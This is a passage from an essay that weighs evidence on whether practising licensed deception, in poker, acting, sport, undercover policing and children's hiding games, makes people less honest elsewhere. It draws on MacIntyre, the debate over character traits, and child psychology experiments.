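The Victorian actor Henry Irving, in his preface to the 1883 English translation of Diderot, disputed the claim that actors must not feel the emotions they play. William Macready had found that he played a bereaved father with new force after burying his own daughter. The French tragedian Talma, when deeply moved, would notice what was happening to his voice. Irving concluded that an actor needs a "double consciousness", in which the emotions have full sway while he stays alert to every detail of his method. This makes role separation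 more plausible, because it doesn't require performers to be cold. Still, Irving and Diderot were both describing control over a performance that lasts one evening, and neither measured honesty. An officer who lives with someone under a false name has to keep up that control at home, without an actor's chance to leave the stage.

### Sport and bracketed morality

Psychologists have looked for a similar separation in athletes. They use the term *bracketed morality* for setting ordinary moral standards aside during a game and putting one's own goals ahead of other people's interests. In *Divergence in Moral Reasoning About Sport and Everyday Life*, Bredemeier and Shields (1984) gave 120 high school and college basketball players, swimmers and non-athletes hypothetical dilemmas from sport and everyday life. The participants' moral reasoning was less mature for the sport dilemmas than for the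 everyday ones.

Researchers have found this gap in non-athletes as well as athletes. I think the result for non-athletes is more interesting, because they have had little practice at setting their morals aside on a court. They seem to do it simply because they know what a game is, as we would expect if the boundary around a game is common knowledge rather than something players build up over years.

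But such a gap does not show that everyday standards are unaffected. A group of teenagers might score 3.5 for reasoning about daily life before joining a basketball team, then two years later score 2.5 for reasoning about basketball and 3.0 for daily life. A researcher who tested them only at the end would find a half-point gap and call it bracketing, although their everyday reasoning had got worse. Other studies regularly found that athletes, particularly in contact sports, reasoned less maturely than non-athletes and approved more of aggression. Sport may have caused this, or rougher people may choose rougher sports.

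Reasoning about invented dilemmas also differs from actual behaviour. Kavussanu and Ring (2020), in *Bracketed morality in adolescence*, point out that very few studies had compared how often people behave well or badly in sport and elsewhere. In one that did, *Bracketed Morality Revisited*, two groups of 331 and 372 people filled in questionnaires about how they treated teammates, opponents and other students at university. They reported treating opponents worse than fellow students, and teammates better. People apparently behave better or worse depending on the setting, which fits poorly with the view that sport simply makes them nastier.

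Kavussanu and Ring compared young footballers' behaviour in sport and at school, and examined whether moral disengagement, which means rationalising bad conduct to avoid feeling guilty, explained the difference. If people rely on rationalisations to keep their conduct in sport separate from the rest of their lives, the separation may not be very secure, because an excuse like "everybody does it" can also be used to justify cheating in an exam. None of these studies followed people from before they took up a sport, and most bad behaviour towards opponents is not deception, so the research on sport is at best indirect evidence about bluffing.

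### Whether games can improve people

Some philosophers make the bolder claim that playing a game well can make someone a better person. In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes an adult who bribes a child with sweets to play chess. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he values what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, he defeats only himself if he cheats. MacIntyre calls chess and similar activities *practices*, and thinks nobody can obtain the goods internal to them without justice, courage and honesty.

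Poker may qualify, because a serious player has to admit which losses were his own fault, wait a long time without acting and stay calm after bad luck. He also has to be scrupulous about the cards and chips, even though he misleads people with his bets. But money is an external good, which people can get in many other ways, and a player who cares only about money is in the same position as the child with the sweets.

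The video game scholar Miguel Sicart thinks that experienced players acquire a practical wisdom, *ludic phronesis*, which helps them recognise what is morally significant in a game and relate it to their own values. *Playing with Integrity* (Coghlan 2024) discusses this alongside Bartel's view that some play lets people express and develop vicious characters. Coghlan argues that a person of integrity can take "moral holidays" by adopting the viewpoint of someone quite unlike themselves. He thinks integrity can fail through rigidity as well as indifference, so refusing ever to play a villain might be a fault. He also thinks that some games give players good reason to feel disgusted with themselves. These accounts describe what a good player would be like, but it is unknown how many players become one.

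### MacIntyre's objection to divided lives

MacIntyre also makes the most troubling objection to role separation. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999), he imagines J, a railway official whose superiors taught him to take no interest in what his trains carried. J kept this habit when the trains carried munitions and when they carried Jews to extermination camps. He later says, sincerely, that he did not know and that it was not for someone in his position to know. MacIntyre still holds him guilty, because J had helped to make himself someone who did not ask what the trains carried.

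MacIntyre thinks modern life encourages a similar habit, which he calls *compartmentalisation*. One of his examples is a company's scientists, who have to keep quiet while the chief executive exaggerates their progress to support the share price. If the scientists falsified data in a journal, their colleagues would expose them and drive them out of the profession. At a party, they may lie to seem interesting or to escape from bores. They switch from one ethics of deception to another as they move between these settings, often without noticing. MacIntyre says this is incompatible with integrity, which he defines as refusing to be one kind of person in one social context and quite another elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison between social roles and stage parts, because people's lives consist largely of the roles they play.

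MacIntyre's objection is that people who separate a role from the rest of their lives lose the ability to judge the role from outside it. He would count a man who deceives people all day and is scrupulous every evening as an example of the problem, so evidence that people can keep the two apart does not answer him. The damage would show in the role rather than in private life, when somebody follows an order he ought to have refused.

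One reply is that a person can follow a single principle and still behave differently in different settings. Someone who believes it is wrong to mislead people who haven't agreed to it can consistently bluff at cards and tell the truth at home. Pogge (2006), in a short defence of role morality, holds that in some roles it is right to disregard considerations that would otherwise be important. MacIntyre accepts something like this. He says an examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if winning will make an arrogant young man more arrogant. But he does not think a lost property clerk's role excuses him for returning a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, and he holds that a moral agent must be able to tell the two cases apart.

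According to MacIntyre, people acquire that ability by having family, friends and co-workers who question their reasoning. A poker player can describe any hand to his sister, and she can tell him that he took advantage of a drunk. An undercover officer can't discuss his work with most of his friends, and the friends he makes in the role don't know who he is. Almost no one can question him except the people who sent him. MacIntyre's objection is therefore weak against a weekly card game but strong against long infiltration.

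MacIntyre probably exaggerates how completely other people are absorbed by their roles. Sinnicks, in a doctoral thesis on MacIntyre's account of work, argues that he overstates how far people accept the definitions of success that dominate modern life. MacIntyre's evidence is also thin. As a minor participant in a study of American power companies in the 1970s, he noticed that executives answered much the same questions differently depending on whether they were answering as executives, parents or concerned citizens. He calls this a mild example, and it hardly shows that they had lost the ability to judge what their companies did.

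### Where spillover should appear

If a role can be kept apart from the person, the clarity of its boundary should matter more to character than the amount of deception inside it. The opponent's consent, the actor's distance and the athlete's bracketing of ordinary morality depend on people knowing where the role ends. Spillover into the rest of life should therefore be rare where the boundary is clear and known to everyone involved, as at a casino table or in a theatre, and more common where it is vague or known only to the deceiver.

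Both sides may recognise a boundary without agreeing where it lies. Two negotiators may both expect some exaggeration but disagree about whether it covers a false claim to have another buyer. This is one reason to be wary of Albert Carr's comparison of business with poker. A boundary may also be clear only to the deceiver. An undercover officer may know exactly when he is on duty, but the people he deceives do not, and if one of them telephones while he is at home with his family, he has to answer in his undercover identity.

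On the habituation view, by contrast, ten years of nightly bluffing should do more harm than one year, however clear the rules are. Researchers could test the two views by varying the amount of practice and the clarity of the boundary. Some people would play a game of deception for one session and others for ten. The researchers would tell half of each group exactly when the game began and ended, and leave this vague for the rest. Everyone would then get a chance to cheat on an unrelated task. If habituation is the main influence, people who played ten sessions should cheat more, whether or not the boundary was clear. If separation works, extra sessions should increase cheating only among people for whom the boundary was vague.

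## The case that selection and circumstances explain the difference

Suppose researchers found that former undercover officers cheat more than other people do. The officers may have been readier to cheat than most people when they joined, or the job may have put them in situations where almost anyone would cheat. Someone who believes in habituation would instead blame the years of practice, and someone who believes in role separation would suspect that the role had no clear boundary. Both would be assuming that deceiving people had changed the officers.

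An undercover officer practises lying often, but he may also have cash to account for, colleagues who don't know where he has been, and a supervisor who sees mostly what he chooses to report. A detective in a shared office has fewer opportunities to cheat. If the officer pads his expenses and the detective doesn't, the officer's practice at lying may have played no part.

### Who joins and who leaves

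People differ in honesty before anyone licenses them to deceive. Personality psychologists measure a trait called Honesty-Humility, and people who score high on it tend to cheat less when an experiment gives them the chance. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour to estimate this link more precisely. If low scorers are also more attracted to bluffing for money or living under a false name, those occupations will have more than their share of cheats before the work has affected anyone. Only evidence about police recruits and card players can show whether low scorers are more attracted to these occupations.

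An invented example shows how misleading the resulting figures can be. In a population of 10,000 adults, 2,000 would cheat on a private test and 8,000 would not, and nobody ever changes from one group to the other. A profession that involves deception attracts 10% of the cheats but only 5% of the others, so it recruits 200 cheats and 400 others. Over the next five years, 120 of the cheats and 80 of the others leave, many of the cheats because their managers catch them.

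| Invented figures | Would cheat | Would not cheat | Share who would cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| New recruits | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Still serving after five years | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Left within five years | 120 | 80 | 60% |

In this example, the work has changed no one, but researchers could reach different conclusions depending on whom they test and when. A researcher who tests the whole profession early on will find that 33% cheat, compared with 20% of the public, and may conclude that the work corrupts people. One who waits five years and tests only those still serving will find that 20% cheat, and may conclude that the work is harmless. Comparing the two results could suggest that the work makes people more honest, since cheating falls from 33% to 20%. Comparing those who left with those still serving could suggest that the job corrupted some people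 and spared the rest, since the rate among those who left is three times as high.

The same reasoning applies to health. If anxious people leave sooner, those still serving will look healthier than those who have left, whether or not the job causes anxiety.

Departures can also hide real corruption. Suppose the work turns 60 of the same 400 honest recruits into cheats, and all 60 are among the 80 of those 400 who leave. The people still serving are the same as before, so a survey of them will again find that 20% are cheats. Only a researcher who also traced the leavers would find that cheats now make up 43% of the original 600 instead of 33%.

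### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

The example assumes that some people are cheats and others are not. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College, Columbia University, tested something close to that assumption on American schoolchildren. Fairchild (2006), in a doctoral thesis on the project's influence, reports that 10,865 pupils from 23 school populations spent an average of four hours each on the tests of deceit. The populations ranged from expensive private schools to an orphanage. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, reports that the children were aged 8 to 16 and mostly in the fifth to eighth grades.

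Hartshorne and May observed how children behaved when they could cheat, lie or steal, apparently without anyone knowing. In one test, pupils answered 120 vocabulary questions. The researchers secretly copied the papers, then handed back the originals with an answer key and let the pupils mark their own work unsupervised. They then checked the originals against the copies to find any answers the pupils had improved. In another test, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes closed. In one version, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

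To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles with a dime in it, then used a seating plan to identify whose box came back without the dime. Planting the dime is hard to reconcile with one of their own rules, that the examiner should avoid deceiving the children. To test for lying, they asked the children whether they had cheated. The children had 22 opportunities to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework.

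The correlation between any two of the tests averaged only about 0.20, where 0 means that one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, for example, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 60% of those who cheated on one test also cheated on the other, compared with 40% of those who had been honest. If honesty were a single strong trait, cheating on the vocabulary test should have been a strong predictor of cheating at a party game.

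Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait. Their doctrine of specificity holds that a child's conduct depends less on any "mysterious entity residing within the child" than on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and whether the child realises what the act implies. They also found that a child's knowledge of right and wrong had no particular relation to the child's behaviour, although a group's standards were related to its conduct.

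This result favours circumstances more than selection, because selection can explain a difference only if people arrive with fairly stable traits. On the illustrative figures above, a police force that rejected every applicant who cheated on one test would reduce cheating on the next test only from 50% to 40%.

But Hartshorne and May also found that more intelligent children tended to be more honest, that social and economic background mattered a good deal, and that deception ran in families to about the same extent as eye colour. The members of an occupation that recruits heavily from one kind of background could therefore differ from the public in honesty before they start work.

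They also found that children who belonged to organisations that claimed to teach honesty deceived about as much as other children. If a club that promotes honesty doesn't make children more honest in class, perhaps a card club needn't make its members less honest. This is only weak evidence against Aristotle's view that people become honest by practising honesty, since much of what the organisations did may have been talk rather than practice. Children or their parents also choose the clubs, so members may have differed from other children to begin with.

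### The philosophers' use of such results

Seventy years later, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used results like these to argue that Aristotle's account of character is wrong about most people. They argued against global traits, which are both stable and robust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), they relied mainly on studies of helping, because psychologists had done so many, and expected research on other virtues to give similar results.

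Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, begins with an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a telephone booth. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin slot helped her, but only one of the other 25 did. Later researchers had trouble replicating this result, but other studies have found that mood affects helping in a similar way. In another experiment that Harman and Doris used, 40 seminary students each passed a man slumped and groaning in an alley on their way to give a talk. Croom reports that 63% of those with time to spare offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late.

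A compassionate person's help should not depend on finding a dime. Doris concludes that people typically lack character in Aristotle's sense and instead have *local traits*, which are stable only within narrow kinds of situation. Someone may be reliably honest in one setting and reliably dishonest in another. Harman went further. *The Indispensability of Character* (2001) describes his claim, which he qualifies, that a person of supposedly distinctive character will do pretty much what anyone else would do in the same situation, apart from random variation.

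Hartshorne and May's study of children is better evidence about honesty than the study of callers that Doris cites, which tested whether people would help a stranger pick up her papers. The philosopher Jesse Prinz uses the children's results to argue that broad labels such as "honest" do not fit people well, since a person who doesn't steal may still cheat.

Doris also imagines a married person whose colleague, after a long flirtation, suggests dinner and wine while the spouse is away. Someone who trusts their own character will go, but Doris thinks anyone who values fidelity should stay at home, because good values may not be enough to resist temptation at dinner. Applied to undercover work, this would mean worrying less about whether recruits are upright and more about sending anyone to live unsupervised among people who trust them.

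### What defenders of character reply

Rachana Kamtekar replies that Harman and Doris attack a crude idea of character. In Aristotle's account, a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately in one's situation, and it requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. People with practical wisdom will be consistent with their own values and plans, even if an observer who counts their actions finds them erratic. Julia Annas has made similar objections.

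Kamtekar's account fits the card player who follows a single principle in bluffing at the table and telling the truth at home. Hartshorne and May's pupils are harder to defend in this way. A child who improved his vocabulary score but did not take the dime might have thought that marking his own test generously hurt nobody. He would then have been following a rule, but not necessarily an honest one.

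Other defenders of virtue ethics accept that most people lack the virtues and say this was always the traditional view. DePaul argues that the experiments came out roughly as Plato would have predicted. Aristotle thought that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear the penalties, not because they find it shameful. Doris objects that virtue ethics loses much of its appeal if hardly anyone can become virtuous. Annas defends Aristotle, but she also criticises the reply that virtue was always thought to be rare.

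If most people do behave well mainly out of fear, secret work could make them behave worse by removing the fear that had kept them truthful. They would not have become worse people, because the licence to deceive could not destroy honesty they never had. Their behaviour would presumably improve again once somebody started checking their expenses.

The best statistical reply is that one test is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of how much history a pupil knows. If the correlation between two single tests is r, the correlation between the average of k such tests and the average of another k is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided that all pairs of tests are about equally correlated. If r is 0.20 and each average covers ten tests, the correlation is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. A general tendency towards honesty could therefore matter a good deal over a year even if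 it barely shows in one afternoon's behaviour.

William Fleeson, Peter Meindl and colleagues repeatedly asked college students, over nine days, about their honesty, compassion and fairness in everyday life, according to a 2025 chapter on moral character in a Cambridge University Press handbook. How a student behaved at one moment predicted how the same student behaved later that day, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.74. Correlations between students' average reports for the two halves of the study were higher, from 0.66 to 0.97. The chapter concludes that these and other findings leave little support for radical scepticism about character.

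That seems right, but the study doesn't fully answer Doris. The students were describing themselves, and some people may habitually describe themselves as honest. Over nine days at college, they also had many of the same lectures, meals and friends, and Doris never denied that people behave consistently when their situations repeat. Hartshorne and May found low correlations when they compared honesty in classrooms with honesty in games and with money. That comparison is closer to the question of whether a police officer who deceives people at work will also do so at home.

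Christian Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks most people have *mixed traits*, which show across many kinds of situation but combine morally good dispositions with bad ones, so they are neither good enough to count as virtues nor bad enough to count as vices. A person might want to think of himself as honest and also want to avoid embarrassment, and so tell the truth about money but lie about why he missed a party. If Miller is right, deceptive work might strengthen people's worse dispositions, or merely trigger them more often, but we should not picture it as turning honest people into liars.

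Mixed traits also allow selection and circumstances to work together. Recruits might differ slightly from the public in how much they mind lying, and a badly supervised job might greatly widen the difference.

### What a licence might teach

If honesty is largely specific to situations, a person can learn from licensed deception without any general trait changing. A poker player learns that a bet needn't reflect the strength of the hand. A new undercover officer learns that he may lie when a target asks where he grew up. Each has learned a fact about one kind of situation and may be as truthful as before in others.

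The psychologist Walter Mischel, whose work began much of the dispute about traits, later developed a model that fits this explanation well. He and his colleagues observed children at a summer treatment camp and found that each had a fairly stable pattern of reactions. One child might stay calm when another child teased him, while a second became aggressive. In Mischel's model, a person's behaviour changes with the situation even if the personality behind it stays the same. A licence to deceive could add one more reaction to the pattern, so that the person lies at the table and otherwise behaves as before.

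However, the model also shows how a licence could spread. In the model, behaviour depends on how the person sees the situation, not how an observer would describe it. A man who feels criticised may react just as defensively at a bowling alley as at the office. In the same way, an officer may come to see questions from his wife and from a suspicious target as the same situation, in which someone is asking where he has been and might find out too much. He would then lie to both, while still filling in his tax return honestly and telling his friends what he thinks of their cooking.

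May thought that habits transfer only to situations that have elements in common. Under this doctrine of specificity, practice could still do harm, but any damage should be greatest in the situations that most resemble the licensed one. Playing poker, for example, might affect a player's honesty more when he haggles over a used car than when he comforts a sick friend. If deceit were a general habit, he should become less truthful in both.

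A single test of cheating could easily miss a change of this kind. Researchers who tested only whether former officers would take money from a box might find nothing, even if the officers had become much more willing to lie to anyone who questioned them closely. More tests of the same sort would not help. *Measuring Overall Moral Goodness* (2025) warns that self-reports, other people's reports and direct observation all suffer from problems such as bias and incompleteness, though less severely for a specific tendency like honesty than for general goodness. Researchers would do better to choose several situations in advance, some similar to the licensed deception and some very different.

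## Children taught to deceive in games

Psychologists who study how young children learn to deceive usually use a simple hiding game. A child hides a sticker or a sweet under one of two cups while an adult's eyes are closed. The adult asks where it is, looks under whichever cup the child points to, and keeps the prize if it is there. The child can win only by pointing to the empty cup. Many three-year-olds never do this. They point to the correct cup ten times in a row and lose the prize each time, to their dismay.

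### Why young children fail to lie

Psychologists explain this failure mainly by *theory of mind*, the understanding that other people have their own wishes and beliefs. It develops in stages. Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) describes an experiment in which toddlers saw an adult prefer broccoli to crackers. When the adult then asked for food, 14-month-olds did not hand over the broccoli, but 18-month-olds did, though they presumably preferred the crackers themselves.

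Most children don't understand that a belief can be false until they are four or five. In the standard test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then somebody moves it. Most three-year-olds expect the character to look where the object really is, while children who understand false beliefs expect the character to look in the old place.

A child who doesn't realise that other people can hold false beliefs has no reason to give them one by lying. On this explanation, the three-year-old points to the right cup because he can't see what pointing to the other cup would achieve, not because he is especially honest. Lying also takes self-control, because the child has to suppress an urge to tell the truth. Psychologists count self-control as part of *executive function*, the abilities people use to direct their own attention and behaviour.

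### Teaching children about other people's minds

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding, Kang Lee and colleagues tested whether learning about beliefs would lead children to start lying. They selected 42 children in China, aged about three, who had told the truth in all ten rounds of the hiding game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the game used sweets, and each child had chosen a favourite sticker to keep if they won all ten rounds.

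The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of training, each with six sessions over about two weeks. One group learned about mental states. In one exercise, an adult showed the child a pencil box, asked what was in it, then revealed that it held something other than pencils. The child had to work out what a person who had not looked inside would expect to find. The other group learned about physical concepts such as quantity.

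All the children then played the hiding game again. Those who had learned about mental states lied in about six rounds out of ten on average, and the others lied in fewer than two. The difference lasted for more than a month.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that born liars had chosen the training. Ding and colleagues tested the children on six consecutive days after the training, and both groups lied more as the days went by, though the trained group continued to lie more than the comparison group. The comparison group was apparently learning to deceive just by playing, so the training may have mostly brought forward a change that was about to happen anyway.

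An average of six lies in ten rounds is also ambiguous. Each child might have lied in about six rounds, or six children in ten might have lied every time while the rest never did. In the first case, children who knew how to win sometimes chose to lose, which would suggest that something other than a lack of understanding held them back. In the second, the training worked on only some of the children.

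Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, ran a similar experiment with older children and a kinder sort of lie. They gave 115 Chinese schoolchildren a disappointing present and excluded the 35 who politely pretended to like it. Another 14 did not finish the study, leaving 66 children aged nine and ten. Half attended four weekly classes where they read stories of misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and joking, and discussed what each character thought the others believed. The researchers left out a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the test. The other children discussed stories about physical events.

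Two weeks after the classes ended, the children who had discussed mental states were more likely to tell a polite lie about a disappointing present. Six months later the effect had faded. This experiment is useful because the children lied outside any game, but they had not practised deceiving anyone. Most parents would also be pleased to see a ten-year-old thank somebody for a dull present. The experiment shows that understanding other people better can lead children to lie more without making them less considerate.

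### Teaching the deception itself

Children can also learn to deceive without lessons. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children who were on average just under three years old played ten rounds of a hiding game against an adult every day for ten days. At first they rarely or never deceived the adult. By the tenth day, most had discovered deception by themselves and were using it systematically to win. Practising a game that rewards deceit therefore leads to more deceit in that game. Aristotle would have predicted this, but so would anyone who thinks the children were only learning how the game works.

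Ding, Lee and colleagues also reversed their earlier experiment, teaching children to deceive and then testing their understanding of minds. According to Medical Xpress' *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits, study finds* (2018), they recruited 42 preschoolers in China, averaging about 40 months old, who initially showed no ability to lie. Over four days, the children hid a treat, such as popcorn, in one hand, and an adult chose whichever hand the child indicated. The researchers taught only one of two groups to lie in order to win. Afterwards, the children who had learned to deceive did better than the others on tests of self-control and theory of mind.

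Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, are not entirely convinced, because the final tests took place the day after four days of practice and the children may have had only a temporary boost from thinking repeatedly about what the adult believed. The effect of the 2015 training, by contrast, lasted at least a month.

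Wang and colleagues followed 104 children in two Chinese kindergartens, starting when they were about four and a half, and tested them three times at four-month intervals. Children who understood false beliefs better at one test lied more in a hiding game at the next, even after the researchers allowed for age, family background, verbal ability and self-control. Children who lied more did not go on to understand false beliefs better. This is mildly reassuring about one kind of vicious circle, in which lying sharpens the abilities that make further lying easier. But nobody assigned the children to lie, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain the pattern.

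Results from other longitudinal studies are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children*, followed three- and four-year-olds at the same four-month intervals. Children who understood that people can want different things lied more later, but understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. A 2019 study by Victoria Talwar and colleagues tested children at four and again at six and found no link between lying and theory of mind at either age or over time.

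Two meta-analyses from 2021, by Lee and Imuta and by Sai and colleagues, found that children with a better theory of mind lie more, but that the association is small. Lee and Imuta found it about as strong for lies that benefit other people as for antisocial lies. The association with executive function is little stronger, if at all. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a meta-analysis of 47 papers, covering 5,099 people aged 2 to 19, in which executive function had a correlation of 0.13 with lying. If half of children lied in some test and half had good executive function, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that about 57% of those with good executive function lied, compared with about 43% of the rest.

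These associations look tiny beside a training effect of six lies against two. A likely reason is that Ding and colleagues picked children who had never lied in the game and lacked a particular piece of understanding, then taught it to them. Most older children already have that understanding. Whether they lie probably depends much more on whether they want to and what they expect to happen if they do.

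### Whether lying in the game is a sign of dishonesty

All the experiments with cups and popcorn measured deceit that was part of a game, so they are much better evidence of children's skill at deceiving than of their willingness to deceive when it is wrong. The adult across the table has agreed to the game, so pointing to the empty cup is no more dishonest than bluffing at poker.

Some evidence suggests that the hiding game may reveal something about a child's character as well as their skill. In Talwar's 2019 study, children who lied for gain in a competitive game at four tended to do so again at six, whereas children who lied to cover up a misdeed at four were not especially likely to do so later. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that lying for gain reflects a fairly stable characteristic, which other researchers have linked to persistent antisocial behaviour. But a child who has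 worked out how to win a game will usually remember how two years later, so stability alone doesn't show whether the characteristic is a moral one.

Removing children's scruples is a more direct way to test whether they affect how children play the game. In the usual version, no one tells the child that lying is allowed, and the child has to infer it from the rules. *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments with children in Singapore in which Chadmen Tan, Xiao Pan Ding and Gail Heyman made this permission explicit. Before the main game, an experimenter told some of the children that giving a wrong answer is usually bad, but that the rules of this game allowed right or wrong answers and they could say whatever they wanted to win. The researchers expected these children to lie more.

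In the first experiment, with 124 children aged three to six, those who had heard the instruction lied less often than those who had not. In the second, with 99 children, the researchers found no significant difference in their planned analysis, but they did find one after adjusting for how often each child had lied in the practice rounds. They then registered the adjusted analysis in advance for a third experiment, with 56 five- and six-year-olds, and found the difference again. Children in both groups still lied in between 60% and 80% of rounds.

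Tan and colleagues suggest that the word "bad" reminded children of the rule against lying, or that the children suspected a secret test of their honesty. On either account, some children who knew how to deceive held back because they thought they should, even though an adult had given them permission. The instruction may instead have made children think the experimenter expected a lie, so they told the truth to outwit the experimenter. This explanation is less convincing because the experimenter always looked under the cup the child pointed to, so a child who tried to win by telling the truth would have lost every time.

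If children have scruples about lying even in a game, the training studies are harder to interpret. The trained children might have lied more partly because they had fewer scruples, not only because they understood how. I doubt this explains much of the effect in three-year-olds. Tan and colleagues left three-year-olds out of their second experiment because the instruction had not seemed to affect them in the first, which suggests that scruples were not holding them back.

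Older children can be more honest than they need to be. *On the developmental origin of intrinsic honesty* (He and Qin, 2020) reports a study in which 225 children aged three to eight drew balls in a ten-round game they could win by lying. The children won 71% of the time, which the researchers estimated meant about two lies each, though they could have won every round. The pattern was similar across ages. Children's willingness to lie evidently doesn't automatically keep up with their ability.

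It is also unclear how closely lying in a laboratory resembles lying at home. *The Early Deception Survey (EDS)* asked parents in several samples about their young children's deceptions, and they reported some from as early as eight months. In a sample of 85 children, the parents' reports were unrelated to how the children behaved in laboratory tests of deception. So a child who has learned to deceive in a game may be no more deceitful at home. In another sample of 130 parents, those who said they encouraged deception had children who deceived more. Such encouragement is close to licensing deception at home, but parents may also encourage a child who is already good at tricks, and most of them said they didn't encourage deception at all.

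### The missing test

None of these training experiments taught children to deceive in a game and then checked whether they had become less honest elsewhere. The closest is *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022), in which Ding, Heyman and a colleague randomly assigned 80 three-year-olds in Singapore to learn strategic deception or do unrelated exercises. They then gave the children a different kind of task, but it measured how well the children resisted being misled rather than how honest they were. Children who had learned to deceive were better at rejecting false information about the names of objects, but no better at rejecting it when somebody pointed to the wrong location.

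Practice in the game thus made children less gullible, but only in one of the two tasks. People who worry about corruption tend to overlook this benefit. Someone who understands how a trick works can also use that knowledge to avoid falling for it. And if a newly learned skill doesn't carry over reliably between laboratory tasks, we can't assume that a readiness to lie would carry over from a game to the rest of a child's life.

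Researchers could use an existing test, the *temptation resistance* test, to check whether children who learn to deceive in a game also lie outside it. An adult tells a child not to peek at a hidden toy, leaves the child alone with it, and later asks whether the child peeked. A hidden camera or observer records what the child did. A child who peeks and denies it has lied without licence to someone who wanted an honest answer. Children could learn the popcorn game one week and take this test with a different adult the next.

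The experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. If 60% of the untrained children who peeked went on to lie, and training raised this to 75%, researchers would need about 150 peekers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 60% of all the children peeked, each group would need about 250 children. An experiment with 42 children in total would probably miss a real effect of this size.

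### Lies that nobody permitted

As children get older, they become more likely to lie about having peeked when told not to, whatever games they play. According to *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, earlier research found that about 35% of three-year-olds and about 90% of five-year-olds lie to hide that they broke this rule. If a parent taught a three-year-old to bluff and caught the child lying two years later, the lie alone would therefore be no reason to blame the bluffing.

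The way adults treat children also seems to affect this kind of lying. Talwar and Lee's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) compared two groups of three- and four-year-olds from the same West African neighbourhood, one of which attended a harshly punitive school. It found that the children at the punitive school were more inclined to lie to hide misbehaviour, and lied more convincingly. Skill and willingness increased together, as Rousseau would have expected, but fear of punishment could have produced both by giving the children a strong reason to lie and to do it well. Families' choice of school may also have reflected how they raised their children.

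NUS (2026) summarises two longitudinal studies from Singapore that link strict or harsh parenting to later dishonesty in children. In one study of 479 families, children whose fathers were stricter and more controlling when the children were four and a half were more likely to cheat at a dart game about a year and a half later. In the other, which followed 302 families, harsh punishment at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which predicted harsher punishment at nine. Punishing a child for lying may therefore give the child another reason to lie.

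An experiment can separate the effect of fear from that of family background more clearly. In *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior*, some children heard an appeal to tell the truth before an adult questioned them. Appeals to the children's own standards worked significantly better when the children did not expect punishment. Their characters could hardly have changed in a few minutes, so the threat of punishment must have made the difference. This supports the view that circumstances can produce dishonesty without practice at deceiving.

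Being deceived may matter as well. In *Follow the liar* (2014), Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested this on 186 children aged three to seven. An experimenter told about half of them that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then admitted that this was a ruse to get them to come and play. All the children then had to identify toys from their sounds. Most of the sounds were easy, such as a voice saying "I love cookies" for Cookie Monster, but the last was Beethoven's "Für Elise", which doesn't belong to any well-known toy. The experimenter asked the child not to peek, then left for 90 seconds, supposedly to take a phone call.

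Among children aged five to seven who had heard no lie, about 60% peeked and about 60% of those lied about it, according to UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie*. Among children to whom the experimenter had lied about candy, nearly 80% peeked and nearly 90% of those lied. The share who both peeked and lied was therefore roughly twice as high, at about 70% compared with about 36%. That single lie had a larger effect on unlicensed lying than most people would expect from years of card games.

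Hays and Carver could not tell why being lied to affected the children's honesty. The children may have copied the adult, or decided that honesty didn't matter much to her, or felt that they owed no honesty to a liar. The last explanation would limit the damage to the child's relationship with that adult, whereas a child who copied her might also lie to other people, much as Bok feared that lying spreads. Having a second experimenter, who had never lied to the child, ask the final question would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

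The three- and four-year-olds peeked and lied at about the same rates whether or not they had heard the lie. Children of that age may not yet understand deception well enough for somebody else's lie to affect them. Psychologists who teach children to deceive in hiding games usually work with this same age group. Even if a child this young stayed honest outside the game, we could not conclude that an eight-year-old would, because the older child understands much better what he is practising.

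## Experiments on whether repeated lying makes lying easier

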